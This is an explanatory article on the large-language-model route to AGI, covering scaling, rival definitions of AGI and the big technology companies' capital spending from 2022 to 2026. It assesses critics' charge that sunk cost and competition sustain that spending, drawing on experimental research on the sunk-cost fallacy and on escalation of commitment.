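# The large language model route to AGI and the charge that sunk cost and competition sustain it

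## Language models, scaling and the money behind them

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained to predict text and then usually trained further to follow instructions, reason and use tools. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Most of the companies behind them aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, says that within a decade AGI has gone from far-fetched speculation to a goal that many of the largest AI organisations hope to reach in the next ten years. The companies' main route is to enlarge language models and train them further. Critics doubt that this route leads to AGI. Some add that the companies keep to it because they have already spent so much and fear falling behind one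 another.

### From text prediction to agents

Training begins with a stage called pretraining, which uses a very large body of text, such as web pages, books and computer code. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network takes in a stretch of tokens and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Its output depends on its parameters, billions of adjustable numbers that start out random. After each prediction, the training program computes a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that actually followed. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. The program then shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. Nobody has to label the data, because the correct next token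 is already in the text. Predicting the next line of a chemistry textbook well requires some grasp of the regularities of chemistry, which is the usual explanation for why such a narrow exercise produces broad abilities.

A pretrained model only continues text. Given a question, it may produce more questions, as if completing an exam paper. Developers therefore train it on examples of good answers and then use reinforcement learning, which is training by reward. The model generates several answers to the same prompt, a scoring system rates them, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make the high-scoring answers more probable. For early chatbots, the score came from a second network trained on the preferences of human raters. Labs have since relied more and more on tasks whose results a computer can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers or programs that must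 pass tests. Models trained this way learn to write out long chains of intermediate reasoning, because answers reached that way are right more often.

An agent is a model running in a loop. The model generates a command, such as a web search or code to run. Ordinary software carries out the command and adds the result to the model's input, and the model generates its next command. The loop continues until the task is done or the budget runs out. Labs now apply reinforcement learning to whole runs. As a result, the two sides of the dispute can mean different things by "language model". A critic who argues that text prediction cannot produce AGI may have the pretrained network in mind, while a defender points to an agent that has a search engine and a proof checker and was trained with extensive reinforcement learning.

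### What scaling has meant

Scaling means improving AI by using more computation, data and parameters. Until about 2024, labs put most of the extra computation into pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters in 2019, and GPT-3 had 175 billion a year later. By a common rule of thumb, pretraining takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so GPT-3, trained on about 300 billion tokens, needed about 3 × 10²³ operations. Fitted formulas known as scaling laws gave labs reason to expect that prediction error would keep falling as parameters, data and computation grew. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla model, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens of training data, outperformed a model four times its size that had been trained with about the same computation but far less text. After that, labs increased data along with model size.

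In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model it had trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length, and labs began to scale that stage of training too. By July 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI was describing the reinforcement learning behind its Grok 4 model as running "at pretraining scale".

The o1 model also scored higher when it used more computation per answer, with the same parameters. On a qualifying exam for the US mathematics olympiad, it solved 74% of the problems when it answered each one once. The score rose to 83% when OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers to each problem, and to 93% when a learned scoring function chose among a thousand. Agents can use even more computation, because a run can go on for days and many copies can work in parallel.

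The claim that scaling has stalled is therefore ambiguous, because returns to larger pretraining runs could shrink while returns to reinforcement learning held up. Several disputes since 2024 have depended on which kind of scaling was meant. The costs also differ. A lab pays for pretraining once per model but pays for computation each time someone uses the model, so a data centre may earn revenue from answers one month and train a new model the next.

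Rising spending has driven much of the growth in computation. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computation for the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the past decade, as the computation that a dollar buys rose about 1.5 times a year and investment in hardware about 2.5 times. Over ten years, those rates compound to a 58-fold gain from better hardware and a more than 9,000-fold gain from spending. They add a third factor, better algorithms, which cut the computation needed for a given result to about a third each year. Together, the three factors increase "effective" computation about 11 times a year, which they round down to 10 and call conservative, though they stress how uncertain each estimate is. On the same figures, if spending held level, this measure of progress would still grow, but at the much slower rate of about 4.5 times a year.

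### Rival definitions of AGI

OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is based on what a system can do, regardless of how it acquired its skills.

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, took nearly the opposite view in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it has had. On this view, high skill at a task is little proof of intelligence, because a developer can produce that skill with enough training data. A system would show general intelligence by doing well at tasks nobody had prepared it for.

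In a more recent proposal, *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues ask whether a system matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They test ten broad cognitive abilities taken from research on human intelligence. OpenAI's GPT-5, then a leading model, scored a little over half of the available points, with none for storing new long-term memories.

A system can pass the first of these tests and fail the others. Suppose an agent, after training on millions of examples of each job, does the work of accountants, programmers and call-centre staff better than they do, but keeps nothing from one assignment to the next. If work like this made up most of the economy, the agent would be AGI under OpenAI's charter. It would not be AGI by Chollet's definition, because it needs so much more practice than a person, and it would fail Hendrycks's test because it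 lacks memory. Conversely, a system with no body might learn as quickly as a bright graduate and remember everything, yet fall short of the charter's standard because a large share of paid work requires hands. So a forecast that LLMs will or will not reach AGI means little until the forecaster has picked a definition, and people on both sides of the argument have not always done so.

### The companies on this route

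OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind make the strongest public models. Meta, xAI and several Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, pursue the same route. The Chinese laboratories release many of their models for anyone to download. Some of these organisations also do other kinds of AI research, but language models take the largest share of attention and computing power.

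GPT-3, released in 2020, could translate, answer questions and write simple code after seeing a few examples in its prompt, although OpenAI had not trained it separately for those tasks. Many researchers concluded that making models larger gave them new abilities. On 30 November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a version trained to hold a conversation, and it reached a mass audience within weeks. GPT-4 followed in March 2023, and by the end of that year Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI had all released models of their own. The reasoning model o1 arrived in September 2024. Four months later DeepSeek published R1, a comparable model, and described how it was trained. Reasoning models soon became standard. During 2025 the labs turned these models into agents, starting with programming. By 2026 agents were taking on projects that would once have occupied a team. Genewein and colleagues cite a 500,000-line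 codebase moved from one programming language to another in under two weeks, nearly a thousand security flaws found in the Linux kernel, and new mathematical proofs.

The companies that choose the research direction are often not the ones that pay for the data centers. Google and Meta do both, but OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent from companies including Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, note that OpenAI has committed to use about two gigawatts of capacity running on Amazon's own AI chips and Anthropic about five. According to 龙's Chinese-language account, *甲骨文电话会*, one of Oracle's chief executives told analysts in September 2026 that OpenAI had trained its GPT-6 Astra model at an Oracle site in Abilene. Anyone who claims that past spending keeps "the labs" on their course therefore needs to specify whose spending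 they mean.

### Capital spending, 2022 to 2026

Capital expenditure is spending on long-lived assets, here mainly data centres and the chips inside them. Wachter and Wachter compiled the figures for 2022 to 2025 from the annual reports of the five companies that account for most AI infrastructure. For 2026, *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) collects the guidance that four of them gave with their October results. Oracle's 2026 figure is what it spent in its financial year to May, as reported in *Oracle spent $55.7B on data centres, plans to raise $40B more* (Stan, 2026).

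| Capital expenditure, $ billion | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 53 | 83 | 132 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 31 | 32 | 53 | 91 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 24 | 28 | 44 | 65 | 170 |
| Meta | 31 | 28 | 39 | 72 | 135–145 |
| Oracle | 5 | 9 | 7 | 21 | 56 |
| Total | 155 | 150 | 226 | 381 | 776–796 |

Spending was flat until 2023, rose by half in 2024 and by more than two thirds in 2025, and looks set to double in 2026. Part of the 2026 increase arises because Microsoft's figures up to 2025 cover financial years ending in June, while its 2026 guidance covers the calendar year, which ends eighteen months after its 2025 financial year. Oracle's entry of $56 billion, by contrast, is too low for the 2026 calendar year, because the company expects to spend $90–95 billion in the year to May 2027. The third quarter of 2026 allows a cleaner comparison. The four companies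 other than Oracle together spent over $210 billion in that quarter, 84% more than a year earlier by Fitzgerald's count.

Not all of this money goes to AI. The totals also cover Amazon's warehouses and delivery network, offices, and older kinds of cloud computing. Wachter and Wachter treat the $155 billion of 2022 as a baseline from before the boom. Subtracting all of that as ordinary business leaves more than $600 billion for 2026, although ordinary business has presumably grown since 2022. AI spending is also not all a bet on AGI. The same servers answer paying customers' requests and run the older kinds of AI that choose advertisements and recommend videos, and the accounts do not separate these uses.

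The table omits some spending. xAI and four specialist firms that rent out AI computing added about $38 billion in 2025, by Wachter and Wachter's estimate, and Oracle's figure excludes chips that its customers buy and install in its buildings. The boom is still very concentrated. In *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026) examined 510 large American companies over ten years and found that the surge occurred in fewer than half a dozen of them, over two years. Those few companies' capital spending equalled 1.2% of US GDP in 2025, a little below telecommunications investment's peak of about 1.5% in the late 1990s. The 2026 total equals about 2.5%. These ratios are rough because the companies report worldwide spending.

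On top of what the five companies have already spent, Bloomberg counted over $3 trillion in future commitments at the end of October 2026, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion*. Leases that have not yet begun, some of them for 30 years, account for $1.3 trillion, and other orders account for $1.9 trillion. Alphabet has the most, over $1 trillion, which is nearly eight times its level a year before, and Meta has more than $800 billion. Here too, some of the money is unrelated to data centres. Alphabet's and Amazon's commitments, for instance, include content deals. One cannot simply add the commitments to the figures in the table, because some of them will appear as capital expenditure in later years.

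The companies can pay for this spending less comfortably than before. Free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment, fell to a combined $62 billion at Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft over the past twelve months, from $209 billion a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald. In the latest quarter it was negative at all but Microsoft. Amazon and Alphabet have still told investors to expect a substantial increase in spending in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend a trillion dollars that year.

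## The critique, premise by premise

With four companies heading towards a trillion dollars of investment a year, an onlooker may well suppose that the people in charge have good grounds for thinking their approach will work. Critics of the LLM route reply that nobody should infer this from the spending. Few of them make the whole case in one place. Assembled from their essays, op-eds and working papers, it runs:

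1. Scaling LLMs will not produce AGI.
2. The labs have evidence of this, or should have.
3. They continue anyway.
4. Past investment and rivalry explain why they continue.
5. So continued spending is no evidence that the route is sound.

Premise 1 is a technical claim about what a kind of system can become, while premise 4 tries to explain why companies act as they do. Critics often make both claims together, but either can be true without the other.

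The critique combines a technical claim, that LLMs will not lead to AGI, with an explanatory claim, that labs keep building them because of sunk cost and competition. Either could be true without the other, but the full critique needs both. A lab could watch its models improve every year, be ready to quit as soon as they stopped improving, and still find that progress ended well short of AGI. The technical claim would then be true and the explanatory claim false. Another lab's directors could ignore every test result and keep building because they cannot face writing off their data centres while a rival expands. If their next model turned out to be AGI, the explanatory claim would be true and the technical claim false. The labs themselves reject both claims, saying that LLMs lead to AGI and that labs build them because the results are good.

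### The technical claim

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science at New York University, has argued since 2018 that neural networks need help from other methods. In 2022 he predicted that scaling would run into diminishing returns and that larger models would still make things up and reason badly. In February 2025 he declared in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* that "pure scaling" had failed. He favours neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules, and thinks designers should build in more knowledge from the start.

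This position is narrower than premise 1 may suggest. Marcus uses "pure scaling" to mean adding data and computation without fundamental design changes, and he allows that scaling may be part of the solution. He also does not think AGI is impossible. In Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025), he calls LLMs useful and expects AGI, if it comes, to deliver what LLMs have not.

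Plenty of people at the labs could agree that pretraining alone will not produce AGI. The disagreement is over whether adding reinforcement learning, long reasoning and tools will. Marcus doubts it. In the February article, he pointed out that labs were showing off their reasoning models on mathematics and code, where checkable answers supply plenty of training data. He expected the gains to carry over poorly to open-ended problems. This prediction is testable, but the failure of larger pretraining runs would not by itself confirm it.

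Servaas Storm, an economist at Delft University of Technology, goes further in *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on ‘Scaling’ AI* (2025), a working paper for the Institute for New Economic Thinking. Storm predicts that four bottlenecks will end the boom, including the one described by the technical claim. He argues that LLMs match patterns and lack a robust world model, a learned internal picture of how things behave that would let them cope with unfamiliar cases. He concludes that more chips cannot make them reliable and that they are "never going to actually work right".

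Much of the paper's evidence is out of date. Storm quotes Marcus saying in March 2025 that coding tools cannot replace an understanding of debugging, and cites a trial in which programmers took 19% longer with the AI tools of early 2025. A year later, AI agents were rewriting whole codebases and finding security flaws. Storm's claim that LLMs will "never" lead to AGI now rests mainly on the argument about how they are built.

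Many AI researchers have shared this doubt. The AI Now Institute, a research and advocacy group critical of the large technology companies, cites a March 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Of nearly 500 AI researchers, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. Respondents answered before most of the agents of 2025 and 2026 existed, and they may have interpreted "current approaches" differently. Still, the survey shows that the technical claim was not a fringe opinion at the time.

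### What the labs knew

Marcus relies on remarks by insiders to support the premise that labs have evidence against their own route. In November 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen said that models were "sort of hitting the same ceiling on capabilities". Soon afterwards, by Marcus's account, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that scaling laws are only empirical regularities and welcomed some scepticism about them. A year later Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in an interview that the gains from scaling were flattening and that the field needed new techniques. In *A trillion dollars is a terrible thing to waste*, Marcus treats the interview as a belated admission of what critics had said for years.

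These remarks show that people near the top of the industry saw one kind of scaling slow down, but not that anyone knew the whole route to be a dead end. In the same speech, Nadella named the computation used for each answer as the next thing to scale, and the labs did scale it, along with reinforcement learning.

The labs' response also complicates the third premise, that they "continue anyway". Marcus writes that all the big companies "keep doing the same experiment over and over", building ever larger LLMs in the hope of AGI. This is fair as a description of the basic design. Yet a lab that moves its effort from pretraining to reinforcement learning when pretraining disappoints has reacted to evidence, even if a critic thinks it should have tried something else.

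Well-informed outsiders also read the evidence differently. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks who now speaks mostly about the dangers of AI, told the Guardian in *‘We could hit a wall’* (2026) that a stall in progress was possible but "a minority scenario". He also warned that a stall could cause a financial crash, because many investors are counting on steady advances. If someone with that outlook expects progress to continue, the labs are unlikely to have plain proof that it will not. The weaker version of the premise, that the labs should have taken the doubts more seriously, still stands.

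### Losing money is a separate charge

Several critics also argue that the spending will never pay for itself. Evidence for this is easy to mistake for evidence for the technical claim. In the trillion-dollar essay, written in late 2025, Marcus asks what it cost to pursue LLMs for so long if they cannot become AGI, and answers roughly a trillion dollars, much of it for Nvidia chips and enormous salaries. He calls this a back-of-the-envelope estimate, and it looks high, because the five biggest spenders' entire capital expenditure from 2023 to 2025, including warehouses, was about $757 billion. LLMs also have paying users, so the money has bought something even if they never become AGI.

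In April 2026 Marcus published a short post, *The Greatest Capital Misallocation in History?* The phrase came from a MarketWatch article on Big Tech's $700 billion of planned investment. According to a summary on the Bayesian Sapien site (2026), the post made no new technical argument. The summary pairs it with an analysis from about the same time by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which thought the investment justified. SemiAnalysis reported that Anthropic's annual rate of revenue had risen from $9 billion to more than $44 billion, and that the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers had risen from 38% to 70%. Both sides argued about returns, and neither set of figures shows whether the product can become AGI.

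Marcus compared the AI labs to airlines in the Financial Times that June, as Ma (2026) reports in *Hyperscalers could end up resembling airlines*. All the labs sell nearly the same product, so they cut prices while paying heavily for hardware that other companies make. The comparison helps separate the two charges. Airliners fly well, but competition keeps airlines' profits low. AI companies could likewise reach AGI and earn little from it if several got there together. Marcus conceded that a reliable and efficient form of AI might be worth the money now going into data centres, but called a bet on the present version "premature".

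Revenue is one of Storm's three other bottlenecks. Storm cites JPMorgan's estimate that the industry would need $650 billion in revenue a year, indefinitely, to earn a 10% return on its planned investment. Costs keep rising even though each token gets cheaper. The price of a million tokens fell by about 98% between late 2022 and August 2025, but a typical business query grew from fewer than 220 tokens in 2021 to about 22,000 in 2025 because models now reason at length.

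Storm adds that most of OpenAI's income comes from other AI companies and little from ordinary customers. An arithmetic error undermines this point. Storm takes 5% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users to be about 4 million subscribers, when it is 40 million. At the $20 a month Storm quotes, 40 million subscribers would pay $9.6 billion a year. That is most of the $13 billion OpenAI expected in 2025 and three times what Storm attributes to paying users.

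The second financial worry is debt. Storm expects the industry to need about $1.5 trillion from the market for highly rated bonds between 2026 and 2030, much of it to buy chips that may be obsolete within two or three years. Storm also thinks the time needed to build a large data centre could grow from two years to seven or more. Customers who ordered gas turbines in late 2025 faced delivery dates around 2030, and the cost of building a gas-fired plant had tripled in three years.

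These arguments conflict. Storm warns of a glut of data centres that will drive prices down, but also that companies cannot build them in time. The more serious the shortage of turbines and electricians, the smaller the glut. The argument about construction delays comes closest to supporting the technical claim, since a lab cannot reach AGI by scaling if it cannot get the electricity. But a power shortage would hold back any approach that needs large data centres.

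### Which critics blame sunk cost

Srini Pagidyala, who writes the blog Srini's Substack, makes the sunk-cost charge explicitly. He argues that once investors have put in their capital, they start to defend LLMs because they are too exposed to walk away, which he calls "sunk cost masquerading as conviction". The better-known critics, including Marcus in the trillion-dollar essay, Storm in the paper on scaling and AI Now in its essay on AGI, never mention sunk cost and mostly give other explanations.

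Marcus blames groupthink and the way venture capitalists are paid. A venture fund typically charges its clients, such as pension funds, an annual management fee of about 2% of their money. On a $10 billion fund that comes to $200 million a year, so very large bets on a plausible story make the managers rich whether or not the investments succeed. Future fees create this incentive, so it would work the same way on the first day of a boom, before there were any sunk costs. It also applies to only part of the industry, because Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta pay for most of the data centres out of their own earnings and borrowing.

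Marcus comes close to a sunk-cost argument when he says that investors may be reluctant "to kick the habit". *Surprise! Why it was so easy for executives and VCs to hijack* (2026), a post on the blog New Savanna, comes closer. It argues that executives and financiers took over the field because they understand scaling but not the science of language and thought. It ends by asking what will happen to all those investments if Marcus is right. A reader could easily infer that nobody wants to find out, but the post does not say so.

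Storm's explanation is rivalry. The paper on scaling describes a fear of missing out and gives Goldman Sachs as an example. The bank set up a team to finance AI infrastructure days after its chief executive voiced concern about the boom. In an earlier paper, *The AI Bubble and the U.S. Economy*, Storm (2025) applies the same idea to countries and says that the United States bet on AGI because it could not risk losing a race with China.

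AI Now focuses more on how talk of AGI helps the companies. It calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments". If a machine will soon solve our hardest problems, any present harm or expense seems small by comparison, and so does any other use of the money. AI Now gives the example of Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, who dismissed the climate harms of data centres on the grounds that people are not organised to solve climate change and AGI has the best chance of doing so. The promise of AGI also keeps investors paying for the computing power that the largest firms already control.

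*Heads I Win, Tails You Lose*, a companion essay from the AI Now Institute, offers a different reason for persistence. It argues that big technology companies can afford to gamble because "the house always wins". They can absorb losses for years, lock customers into their products and count on government support. If that is right, sunk cost is less needed to explain why they persist. A company that loses little if the bet fails and gains enormously if it succeeds may sensibly continue at long odds, regardless of what it has already spent.

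In July 2026 The Atlantic published Alex Reisner's *Generative AI Is an Engineering Disaster*. The AI researcher Aidan Clark replied that LLMs are the only thing anyone has found that works. His reply doesn't rebut the technical criticism of LLMs, because the best available method may still be badly engineered or fall short of AGI. It does weaken the claim that sunk cost and competition sustain the LLM route, because if every alternative has done worse, a company with no past investment and no rivals would also choose LLMs.

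The strength of this reply depends on how thoroughly researchers have explored the alternatives. In *The Second Worst $100B Investment in The History of AI?*, Marcus complains that spending on LLMs draws talented people away from other approaches. Researchers such as Sara Hooker and François Chollet have raised similar worries about neglected alternatives. An approach with a thousandth of the funding will probably produce fewer results, whatever its merits. Clark's observation is therefore good evidence about what a company should build this year, but weaker evidence about which approach would win with equal support.

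### What motives can and cannot show

The argument's conclusion is that spending is no evidence of whether the route is sound. That follows only if the labs would be as likely to continue on an unsound route as on a sound one. Suppose an observer gives LLMs an even chance of leading to AGI and then sees the labs continue. If the labs would continue with a probability of 95% on a sound route but only 30% on an unsound one, the observer should now put the chance at 95/(95 + 30), or 76%. If rivalry and the fear of write-offs would keep them going 90% of the time on an unsound route, the figure is 95/(95 + 90), or about 51%, barely above the original 50%.

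So the explanatory claim can support the conclusion even if the technical claim is false. But critics must show that the pressures would keep labs going despite bad results, not merely that the pressures exist, because a lab can fear its rivals and still stop when its models stop improving. Even if they show this, the observer's estimate does not fall below the initial 50%, because evidence of poor motives removes a reason for confidence in LLMs but gives no reason to expect failure.

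Even if greed or fear keeps the money coming, it doesn't follow that LLMs will fail. To conclude that it does is to commit the genetic fallacy, which is judging a belief true or false by how people came to hold it. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its tail. A daydream is poor evidence about benzene, but chemists established by experiment that the molecule is a ring. The argument can also be circular. Critics infer that the labs have bad reasons partly from the premise that the evidence is against LLMs, so they can't then use those bad reasons to show that the evidence is against LLMs.

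Marcus and Storm mostly avoid the fallacy because they argue separately that the technology falls short. AI Now comes closer to committing it. The institute observes that AGI is too loosely defined to argue about easily, then says the more urgent question is whom the focus on AGI serves. That is a reasonable question about power and public money, but its answer has no bearing on what LLMs can become.

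Motives matter much more when a claim must be taken on trust. In January 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company knew how to build AGI. Outsiders could not inspect that knowledge, so they had to rely on his honesty and judgement. AI Now notes that such announcements are central to the companies' appeals for investment, which is a reason to give his statement less weight. Motives matter less when a computer program passes its tests, because anyone can run the tests again. Even so, companies choose which results to publish, and genuine successes may give too favourable a picture when failures go unpublished.

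The critics have interests of their own. Marcus founded two AI companies, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Could an Alternative AI Save Us From a Bubble?*, and sold one to Uber. He has also staked much of his public reputation on the limits of deep learning. Sutskever left OpenAI and founded Safe Superintelligence, which raised $2 billion in April 2025 at a valuation of $32 billion, before it had a product. A small laboratory with a famous founder has more to offer investors if progress needs new ideas than if it needs the largest data centres. Sutskever's technical argument still deserves consideration, but his verdict on scaling should be treated with as much caution as Altman's confidence. Nadella's scepticism is harder to attribute to self-interest, since Microsoft had already invested billions in OpenAI.

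## Sunk cost: what it is and whether it explains the spending

Pagidyala accuses AI investors of "sunk cost masquerading as conviction". A sunk cost is money or effort already spent that cannot be recovered. The sunk-cost fallacy is continuing because of past spending when the future costs outweigh the future benefits. A company can therefore continue a disappointing project, and even lose money on it overall, without committing the fallacy.

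Suppose a company has spent $100 billion on an AI system and needs another $50 billion to finish it. If it expects the finished system to earn $40 billion, it should stop, because finishing would add $10 billion to its losses. If it expects $60 billion, it should finish, because the project would then lose $90 billion overall instead of $100 billion. But if a rival approach would cost $120 billion from scratch and earn $160 billion, and the company can pursue only one of the two, it should switch, because the rival would gain $40 billion from here and finishing the current system would gain $10 billion.

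| Choice, $ billion | Still to spend | Payoff | Gain from now on | Overall result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0 | 0 | 0 | −100 |
| Finish, low payoff | 50 | 40 | −10 | −110 |
| Finish, high payoff | 50 | 60 | +10 | −90 |
| Switch to the rival | 120 | 160 | +40 | −60 |

Switching is the better choice, even though it costs more than twice as much as finishing and means the first $100 billion bought nothing. Every figure in the last column includes that $100 billion, so it cannot change their order.

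The same arithmetic sometimes favours staying with the current route. A rival route with an expected gain of only $5 billion would not be worth a switch, although the company would have done far better to choose it at the start. Past spending matters legitimately here because it has made one route cheaper to finish. An outsider who sees a company complete a project at an overall loss of $90 billion cannot tell whether anyone reasoned badly without knowing what the company expected from the last $50 billion.

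### What the experiments found

The best-known field evidence comes from *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*. Arkes and Blumer (1985) charged the first 60 people who asked for a season ticket at a university theatre either $15, $13 or $8, at random. Everyone could see the same ten plays. Over the first five, people who had paid the full $15 used 4.11 tickets each on average, while the two discount groups used 3.32 and 3.29. Over the last five, the groups did not differ significantly. This is weak evidence, because each group ended up with fewer than 20 people, a $7 discount had no more effect than a $2 one, and the difference over the first five plays was significant only on a test that looked for an effect in the predicted direction.

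AI companies are deciding whether to spend more, whereas the theatregoers were deciding whether to use something they had already paid for. Arkes and Blumer used imaginary cases to study decisions like the companies'. They asked students to imagine being president of a company that had put $10 million into a plane that radar could not detect. When the project was 90% complete, another firm began selling a plane that also evaded radar and was faster and much cheaper to run. Of 48 students, 41 said they would spend the last 10% anyway. Another 60 students considered whether to spend $1 million to start such a plane when the better one was already on sale, and only 10 said yes.

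Another of their questions is closer to the AI dispute, because a better replacement is available. The students imagined owning a printing company that could buy a bankrupt competitor's press for $10,000. That press was 50% faster than their own and cost half as much to run. When the company had recently spent $200,000 on delivery trucks, 77% said they would buy the competitor's press. When the company had spent the money on a new press that it could not resell, only 53% said they would. Some of those who refused said they already had a good, expensive press.

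Past spending also seemed to affect what the students believed. Those whose imaginary company had already invested in the plane put its chance of financial success at 41%, compared with 34% among those starting afresh. The gap is small, but it makes it harder to separate sunk cost from sincere confidence. An executive who expects language models to lead to AGI may be more optimistic because the money has already been spent. Economics students who had covered sunk cost in class that semester chose no better than psychology students on a question about two ski trips.

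Barry Staw's *Knee-deep in the big muddy* (1976) started a separate line of research on escalation of commitment, which means putting more resources into a failing course of action. Business students played an executive who had to give $10 million of research money to one of two divisions. Half were then told that, five years later, their chosen division had done badly and the other well, and the rest were told the opposite. The students then divided another $20 million between the two divisions. According to *Escalation Bias* (Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek, 1993), students whose chosen division had done badly gave it 64.8% of the new money, about $13 million, while those whose division had done well gave theirs 46.0%. The pattern was weaker among students who read that somebody else had made the first decision, which suggested that people were trying to justify their own judgement.

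Staw's experiment did not show that the extra money was a mistake. As Armstrong and colleagues point out, the students had too little information to tell which division would earn more from further investment. A student could reasonably have thought that a struggling division needed the money.

The finding has also been hard to reproduce. Armstrong and colleagues moved the scenario to advertising and product design and ran seven comparisons with 365 people. In five of them, people put less into their original choice after bad results than after good ones. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, translated Staw's original scenario into Polish and also analysed data from 365 people. Their participants gave more to whichever division was doing well, regardless of who had made the first choice. However, they left out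 a step in which Staw had asked the students to justify their initial decision in writing, and writing down reasons may be part of what commits people to them.

Other studies have given Staw's findings more support. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), which registered its methods in advance, found partial support. In *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action*, Martens and Orzen (2021) ran an experiment using the standard methods of experimental economics. Their participants reacted differently to bad news when it came with a financial loss and when they had made the investment themselves.

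The plain sunk-cost effect, which doesn't involve personal responsibility, is better supported. Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2020), in *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, had people work at a task to earn a lottery ticket, then offered to swap it for one that was better in every respect. They found that 23% kept the ticket they had worked for. Roughly a third of that effect came from the general tendency to overvalue what one owns, leaving most of it attributable to sunk cost. But Białek and colleagues cite an experiment by Negrini, Riedl and Wibral in which the same people honoured sunk costs in hypothetical stories and did the reverse in actual choices. Pooled analyses of the published experiments find a clear average effect, though its size varies with the kind of decision.

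So the sunk cost tendency exists but is uneven, and nearly all of this evidence concerns individuals, often students, with little or nothing at stake. Finance departments, boards and lenders review a data centre worth tens of billions of dollars. They might catch the error, or they might have reputations of their own to protect. The experiments make the charge against AI companies plausible, but they don't show that it is likely to be true.

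### When past costs deserve weight

Some philosophers and economists deny that honouring sunk costs is always a mistake. Thomas Kelly argues in *Sunk costs, rationality, and acting for the sake of the past* (2004) that what we do now can redeem what people did earlier. Marginal Revolution's *When is it rational to honor sunk costs?* (2004) quotes his example of someone who would prefer that other people's significant sacrifices for a worthwhile goal not be in vain. What we do today can't undo the sacrifices, but it can determine whether they were part of a success or a failure, and somebody may reasonably care about that. A founder might feel this way about colleagues who gave ten years to a research programme, but shareholders who want a return on their money have no such reason.

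A more practical defence, from the Prindle Institute (2022), an ethics centre, is that a known weakness for sunk costs can be useful. Someone who doubts they will bother to go to a concert can buy a ticket in advance, knowing they will hate to waste it. The ticket also helps convince a sceptical friend that they will go. Similarly, a utility asked to build a power station for a single AI company will want evidence that the company will still be a customer when the station opens, and money the company cannot get back is good evidence.

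Past spending can also be evidence that a project is worth continuing. The economics blog Conversable Economist (2011) quotes a model in which an investor pays for a project in two stages and may have forgotten the original forecast by the time the second payment is due. A large first payment suggests that the forecast was favourable, so a forgetful investor has some reason to continue. The model suits a household or a small firm better than a listed company, which can look up its old forecasts.

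In *Do Sunk Costs Matter?* (2010), McAfee, Mialon and Mialon gave broader economic reasons why it can make sense to take sunk costs into account. A project that has already absorbed a lot of work may be closer to success. People who abandon projects may get a reputation for it, which makes partners wary. And a company may stick with a project because it has spent the money it would need to start an alternative. This last reason has become more relevant to AI as free cash flow at the big technology companies has shrunk.

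Apart from Kelly's, these reasons all concern the future, and none of them would justify finishing an inferior plane merely because it is 90% built. But they mean that an AI company's plans can depend on its past spending without anyone having made a mistake.

### The record of the AI companies

Sunk cost can't explain why a company that has not yet invested in language models would choose them. xAI, founded in mid-2023, and DeepSeek, which a Chinese hedge fund set up the same year, could have tried any approach, and both chose language models. The fund already owned thousands of Nvidia chips, but those could have run other kinds of AI. Whatever attracted the two companies to the LLM route could also explain why the older laboratories stay on it.

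Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, belongs less clearly on this list. Sutskever has doubts about scaling, so one could as easily cite the company as a newcomer using its freedom to look for another approach.

Sunk costs may also affect newcomers more than their financial accounts suggest. *The Interpersonal Sunk-Cost Effect* (Olivola, 2018) reports eight experiments, with 6,076 participants, in which people changed their choices because of costs that somebody else had borne. A founder might be reluctant to see the industry's investment wasted, or might have spent a career acquiring skills useful only for language models. But this is a much weaker force than the one critics describe. xAI, for example, had no write-off to avoid. A more plausible objection is that the newcomers copied the leaders, but that would be herding rather than sunk cost.

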